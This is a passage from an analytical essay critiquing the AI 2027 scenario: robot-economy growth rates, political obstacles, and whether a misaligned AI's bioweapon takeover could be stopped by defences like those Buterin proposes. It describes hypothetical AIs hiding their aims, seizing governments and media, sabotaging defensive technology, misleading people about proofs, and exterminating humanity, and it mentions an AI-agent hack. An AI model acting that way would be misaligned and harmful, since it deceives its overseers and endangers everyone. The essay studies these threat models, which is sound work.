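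The robots would also have to be useful. Denain and Rivière note that most humanoids sold today can't do much real work, and that buyers mainly want them for research or marketing. Patel reports that Erdil expects AIs in 2027 to control robots well enough to do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. Kokotajlo replies that current progress isn't the right guide, because by the time the buildout starts, a million superintelligences would be designing the robots and controlling their arms. If such AIs exist by then, he seems right about the software, but better software wouldn't shorten the wait for gears.

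### Counting the whole supply chain

The best evidence for a doubling time of about a year comes from *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), written by someone outside the AI Futures Project. It uses the American government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from all the others. The entry for aluminium, for example, includes electricity, ore and machining. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry owns. The tables include the mines and steelworks that the car-factory comparison leaves out.

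Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, replaced the human workers in these tables with robots and computer chips, which the economy also has to build. He then used a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if they reinvested everything they made. If a year's output, after covering running costs and repairs, could replace 70% of all existing equipment, and each new machine started work at once, the economy would double in about a year. Binder found roughly this rate for American production methods of 2017. With construction time included, the economy still doubles in well under two years.

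Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it makes, and extra factories would have nobody to work in them. Robots remove the labour shortage, and Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. A few jobs that robots can't do wouldn't stop the growth. If humans still had to do one task in 20, people freed from the other 19 could move to that task, and output could rise 20-fold before labour ran short.

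Materials don't seem to be a serious obstacle either. Mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its cost would barely slow growth. Oil would run short, and replacing fossil fuels at today's costs would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he had looked into minerals people suggested as bottlenecks and none came close to being one, though he couldn't remember which minerals they were. Binder's tables are better evidence, but they average over whole industries and could miss a shortage of one specialised part, such as the reducers.

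Binder's result is for an economy that is already fully automated, and getting there takes longer. He modelled the transition from today's economy and found that electricity generation would take about four years to double, then another two to double again. Robot production would go from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years, similar to the 46 million robots implied by the scenario, but the power supply would grow much more slowly than the scenario requires. However, Binder assumes human-level AI and no new technology. Superintelligent engineers would presumably do better, but nobody has a good way to estimate by how much.

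Epoch AI's essay calls for people to choose a specific technology, state how many AIs there are and what they can do, and then work out how long the engineering would take. Its writers knew of only one public example, also by Binder. He designed a minimal solar power system for a world with plenty of robot labour and found that it could double in weeks. If that design is sound, electricity might not hold the buildout back for long, though the robots would have to exist first.

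Binder argued in an interview with Forethought (Moorhouse, 2026) that a robot economy could double roughly every year even under heavy regulation. Forethought is a research group whose account of an "industrial explosion" the AI 2027 authors largely endorse. One forum user who shared the interview thought Binder had shown that such growth is possible but had said very little about how likely it is. That seems fair, because the tables show how fast an economy would grow if it reinvested nearly everything, and whether anyone would run one that way is a political question.

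The AI Futures Project still expects growth of this order. Kokotajlo and colleagues' *AI 2040* has world GDP rising about 200-fold during the 2030s, an average doubling time of just under 16 months, even though governments severely limit robot production. GDP measures value, while Binder measures physical output, so the figures below are only roughly comparable.

| Estimate | Doubling time |
|---|---|
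| AI 2027, zones without outside trade | About 1 year |
| AI 2027, growth 1.5 orders of magnitude faster than today | 7.6 months |
| Binder, everything reinvested | About 1 year |
| Binder, half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| Binder, electricity at the start of the transition | About 4 years |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, world GDP in AI 2040 | Just under 16 months |

### Land, permits and habits

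Other critics expect people to slow the buildout, whatever the machines can do. In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, Douthat (2025), a *New York Times* columnist who has written about zoning, told Kokotajlo that he doubted the timeline more than the outcome. He pointed out that a superintelligence with a perfect design for a robot factory would still need land and supply chains, and that people control both. He would bet on five to ten years between the design and large numbers of factories.

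Kokotajlo called this reasonable but expected it to go substantially faster. He imagined AIs telling the president that they could transform the economy in one year if the government cut red tape, or in ten if it didn't, with China facing the same choice. He told 80,000 Hours that ordinary obstacles would slow the buildout "enormously", which is why it takes a whole year. The wartime factories had to overcome regulations and shortages too, so in his view a speedup based on them already allows for such delays.

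That reply works for obstacles that existed in 1942, but less well for those that the war itself removed. Most Americans then wanted the bombers, and the factories created jobs, whereas the robot factories would put the public out of work. The Algorithmic Bridge (2025), a newsletter, argued more generally about AI 2027 that once intelligence is plentiful, other things hold back change, including protests, paperwork, nervous officials, workers with established routines and the time it takes to build robots. The zones answer part of this objection, since they are new sites where few people have routines to protect, but they do little about the protests.

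Binder thinks resistance would mostly move the factories elsewhere. If one American state banned the robots, a neighbouring one would take the investment, and a country that refused them would fall behind others. This makes a permanent halt unlikely, but resistance could still cause a delay of a few years, which would be enough to make the scenario's dates wrong.

The authors disagree about the speed. Alexander said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he saw only about a 20% chance of events moving as fast as in the scenario, and that the pace was Kokotajlo's estimate. Kokotajlo asked Patel when a robot economy could manage without people, and Patel guessed around 2040. Kokotajlo replied that they agreed on the basic process, in which AIs learn by building things and trying them out, but disagreed about whether it would take one year or ten.

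If Patel's estimate is right, the AIs would have to keep hiding their aims for more than a decade while depending on people for power and repairs. A single convincing discovery of those aims during that time could lead to a shutdown, if anyone was still able to order one.

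## The bioweapon attack and whether people could defend themselves

By 2030 in AI 2027's race ending, nobody is left who could order a shutdown. In mid-2030 the AI Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities. They spread quietly and infect almost everyone, and then the AI triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours. Drones kill the few survivors, such as preppers in bunkers and sailors on submarines. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies for study or possible revival, which is why, according to a footnote, "arguably" only a few people died.

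### Why Consensus-1 attacks

Consensus-1 kills people because they are in the way of further building, not out of fear. By late 2029 everyone knows that the AIs could overpower humanity, and most people wouldn't resist anyway. Consensus-1 controls governments and the media so completely that it easily gets permission to build where people live. But at the authors' own growth rate, people probably wouldn't be in the way by the time of the attack.

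An AI might give up little by sparing people, even on a crowded planet. In a reply to the essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, a commenter guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a trillionth and a billionth more resources. Developing industry as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, but keeping the Earth liveable would probably delay the AI by closer to a month than a year. The commenter still put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at around 50%.

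Agent-5 puts off a coup for years to be safe, so an AI like it could accept a month's delay to spare eight billion people if it cared about them at all. It might have to hurry if another AI were competing for the same resources, but Consensus-1 has no rival. AI 2027 acknowledges in another footnote that if Agent-4 thought the Earth was special, the AIs could preserve it and mine Mercury and the asteroids instead.

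So the motive leads Consensus-1 to kill everyone only if it values people less than a very small gain. AI 2027 gives it goals of that kind. Some of Agent-4's drives involve winning approval, and after 2030 the AIs satisfy those drives with bioengineered human-like creatures that sit in offices and excitedly approve of everything. This illustrates how an AI could value something like human approval without valuing the people who now supply it.

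In November 2026, Kokotajlo and Erdil discussed how well powerful AIs would treat people and how much it matters that today's AIs mostly seem nice. Patel called this an important crux. In the scenario, an AI's niceness is poor evidence of how it will treat people, because Agent-5 is always gracious while it plans the takeover.

Other writers on AI risk also disagree about how many people would die. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, expects a takeover to kill a large fraction of humanity but thinks literal extinction is unlikely. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, call extinction the expected outcome of building superintelligence with anything like current methods. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, partly because people would fight back before industry crowded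 them out. Hardly anyone fights back in AI 2027, which removes one of the stronger reasons an AI might have for killing everyone.

### Would the weapons spread?

Buterin questions whether the attack would work. In the scenario, medicine cures ageing by 2029 and nanobots are emerging by 2030. In an essay that Kokotajlo reposted, Buterin argues that people with such technology could also clean indoor air with filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light. Constant automatic testing could tell them within hours that they were infected. Sequencing machines could detect viruses that nobody had seen before, which the PCR tests used for Covid-19 can't do because they look for known genetic sequences. New treatments could strengthen the immune system. He also wrote that if the world's strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install lamps and filters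 in buildings.

Buterin estimated how far these measures would reduce R0, the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak shrinks when each case causes fewer than one new case on average. He guessed that better air would cut transmission 4-fold, prompt quarantine 3-fold and a modest immune boost 1.5-fold. If the effects multiply, together they cut it 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18-fold. He put the total reduction at perhaps 10- to 20-fold, which he said would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles.

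Measles is the hardest test, with an R0 usually put at 12 to 18. An 18-fold cut in transmission would just about contain it, but a 10-fold cut wouldn't. The measures would also have to reach nearly everyone. If each one reached only 80% of the transmission it is meant to reduce, better air would leave 0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 4 = 40% of transmission in place, compared with 25% at full coverage. The same calculation for the other two measures brings the total cut down to about 7-fold.

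Quarantine after testing works only if the tests can detect the disease, and the scenario's weapons are designed to spread unnoticed. Without the quarantine factor, the reduction is 4 × 1.5 = 6-fold.

| Defences | Cut in spread | New cases per case, R0 of 12 | New cases per case, R0 of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of Buterin's range | 20-fold | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| His three measures, full coverage | 18-fold | 0.7 | 1.0 |
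| Bottom of his range | 10-fold | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| His three measures, 80% coverage | 7-fold | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Full coverage, but tests miss the disease | 6-fold | 2.0 | 3.0 |

Most respiratory viruses are far less contagious than measles. The first strain of Covid-19, with an R0 of roughly 2 to 3, would die out under any of these cuts. But an AI choosing a weapon would know which defences it had to beat. Buterin thinks much larger cuts are possible. He lists more speculative defences, such as microscopic filters inside the body and a wearable device that prints and injects treatments as soon as they are needed. He admits that his biological arguments don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules), but he thinks neither could produce such a sudden, clean victory.

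The scenario's attack would fail if defences held the number of people each case infects to 0.7 on average. Each person infected in the original release would then lead to about two further cases on average before the chain died out, so the weapons would fall far short of infecting almost everyone.

Early detection of a quiet pathogen also looks feasible without a superintelligence. In *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025) considered a virus that infects much of the population before anyone has visible symptoms. They proposed reading 145 billion short stretches of genetic material a day from wastewater at ten major international airports, and 16 million longer ones from the nasal swabs of 10,000 volunteers. They concluded that physical defences could plausibly protect the United States until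 drugs or vaccines arrived, and that a single government could afford the investment. This supports Buterin's view of the technology. But they assume that officials act quickly and the public complies, and in 2030 the officials would be taking advice from Consensus-1.

Another RAND team asked whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, described the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. Nuclear war did not meet that standard, because some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. A pandemic was a plausible threat, but a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, when a few thousand could eventually revive the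 species. The main obstacle for the AI would be communities that cut themselves off when the outbreak began.

Vermeer's team found that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the goal of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to win human help and hide its actions, and the ability to keep operating without people. Consensus-1 has all four by mid-2030, and its drones kill the isolated survivors. The study therefore doesn't rule out the attack, but it does show that pathogens alone would probably not be enough and that the attack depends on the AIs having already gained people's trust and acquired robots.

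### Could Consensus-1 switch the defences off?

Buterin says his defences would protect large numbers of people only under three conditions. Local authorities that Consensus-1 doesn't control would have to run physical security, including protection against disease and drones. Consensus-1 would have to be unable to hack all of their defences at once. And its control over the flow of information would have to be loose enough that some people still wanted to defend themselves.

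The race ending completely violates the third condition, and it violates the first in the two countries that matter most, the United States and China. The scenario is vaguer about the rest of the world, which watches the American and Chinese arms buildup in horror but then lets the AIs open zones on its own land. Buterin thinks that countries could keep or lose local control, depending on whether their governments combine local and open-source systems or rely on one supplier. Kokotajlo agreed that the United States could arm itself in a way that would be safe even if all of OpenBrain's AIs were misaligned. He doubted that it would, because doing so would slow the country down against China and American leaders would already have decided that the AIs were trustworthy.

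Buterin is more optimistic about defending against hacking than most security experts, as he acknowledged. He expects computer security to favour defenders in the end. Attackers and defenders can both use AI to find bugs, but a developer can run the search before releasing the program and fix what it finds. Some bugs will remain because people can't say exactly what they want a program to do, and others because nobody bothers to secure unimportant software. He argued that neither reason applies to a system that keeps people alive. He also cited a fall in bugs per thousand lines of code, but he took it from a survey by an AI research tool and it covers only software written with the best security methods, so it is weak evidence about the systems most people use.

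Buterin's better argument uses the scenario's own assumptions. The scenario has 100 million superintelligent AI copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. Buterin said that if they can't write code without dangerous flaws, superintelligence must be much weaker than the authors imagine. He seems right that such code would be possible, but those copies would be working for Consensus-1. Buterin himself expects an attacker with sole access to a superintelligent bug-finder to find plenty of bugs in the short term, and his long-term forecast depends on defenders having such tools too.

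Mathematical proofs might let people use code from an AI they don't trust, since a simple program can check a proof written by a much more capable system. Thane Ruthenis doubted this in the discussion of bargains with AIs. He expected a superintelligence to exploit bugs in the checking software or to mislead people about what the proof established.

In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped investigate, discussed it with Patel (2026) in *Ajeya Cotra*. The hack fits Buterin's expectation that attackers will do well at first, but it doesn't test his claim about systems that an equally capable AI has checked in advance.

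### Who would build the defences?

Abram Demski first replied to Buterin that a superintelligence would probably find a better way to kill people than any that humans can think of, so finding flaws in one plan shows little. Vermeer's team gives this some support, since it found a second possible route to extinction through industrial greenhouse gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide. But taken alone, the argument is too easy, because it could be made against any defence. Buterin's measures would also work against whole classes of weapons, including airborne diseases that nobody has yet imagined.

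Demski's second reply is stronger. In the race ending, the best AIs are all allied, and people would depend on them for defensive technology. The AIs could fail to invent whatever would stop a takeover, or supply a poor version. Kokotajlo said much the same about the wearable device. He would expect it to exist if an aligned superintelligence were competing with the misaligned ones. Otherwise, only OpenBrain's AIs and their offshoots could develop it, and they would sabotage it where that helped their plans. This answers Buterin directly, because his argument from the cure for ageing assumes that an AI able to produce a cure would also produce the defences.

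Buterin's case therefore needs a trustworthy AI outside the alliance that isn't too far behind the strongest one. Kokotajlo thought a lag of six months would probably be too long, since the stronger AI might find a plan the defenders had missed. Six months seemed tolerable to Tom Davidson, because building physical infrastructure takes years and the takeover would too. In the scenario, about two and a half years pass between superintelligence and the attack, which favours Davidson if such an AI exists and the leader hasn't already crippled the company that made it.

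Eliezer Yudkowsky, who hadn't yet read Buterin's essay, doubted that people build defences before they need them. He pointed out that even after Covid-19, governments didn't shut down laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous or invest massively in fast defences. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report on exercises about advanced AI and an engineered virus, still lists better biological surveillance and early warning among proposed capabilities. In AI 2027, people have even less reason to prepare, because earlier warnings about AI-enabled bioweapons didn't come true and made the people who gave them look foolish.

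Yudkowsky's examples come from a world where defences are expensive and slow to build. Buterin argues that AI would make them cheap, and that some, such as clean air, would be worth having just to prevent ordinary colds. People would therefore be more likely to install filters even if they didn't believe AI was a threat. The argument is weaker for constant sequencing, which costs money every day and seems useless until it finds something.

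### Survival and control

Kokotajlo said his gut feeling was that real events would be much less clean than the story, which he and his co-authors had kept simple partly to save words. He could imagine a messy war instead of a single decisive strike. He also agreed that longer timelines would leave more room to develop and deploy defences. But if the company and the government already trusted a misaligned superintelligence, he thought the situation would still be grim, because the AI would be more skilled than its opponents and in a stronger position.

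Buterin argues that a high probability of even partial failure would deter an AI in a powerful position from attacking at all. He doesn't claim that people would win such a war. His argument is plausible given how cautious the AIs in the scenario are, but deterrence also depends on how much the AI would lose if its attack failed. When Agent-5 held back in 2027, people could probably still have switched it off. By 2030, the survivors of a partly failed attack would face an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies, and they would deter Consensus-1 only if they could still destroy something it valued.

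Kokotajlo made a similar point about Buterin's three conditions. He agreed that meeting them could prevent a sudden, total victory, but he did not agree that it would stop Consensus-1 from winning. He wrote that a power grid no superintelligence could hack would not be enough for France, because France would also have to defeat Consensus-1's army.

Buterin had asked whether an AI could easily kill everyone, but Kokotajlo's reply is about who would hold power afterwards. It doesn't show that the attack in the story would work, though it is a strong argument that people would not regain control, provided the robots exist by then. If the robot economy grows as slowly as some critics expect, the robot army would be smaller and people would have longer to prepare.

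Even if Buterin's defences deterred the AI from attacking, it would still be running the governments and the factories. People would survive, perhaps comfortably, for as long as it found an attack too risky or not worth the trouble. Buterin wrote that defence is unrealistic "precisely in those worlds where one actor gets very far ahead", and the race ending describes such a world. His essay gives good reasons to stop any single AI from gaining such a lead, but much weaker reasons to think people could protect themselves from Consensus-1 once it had done so.
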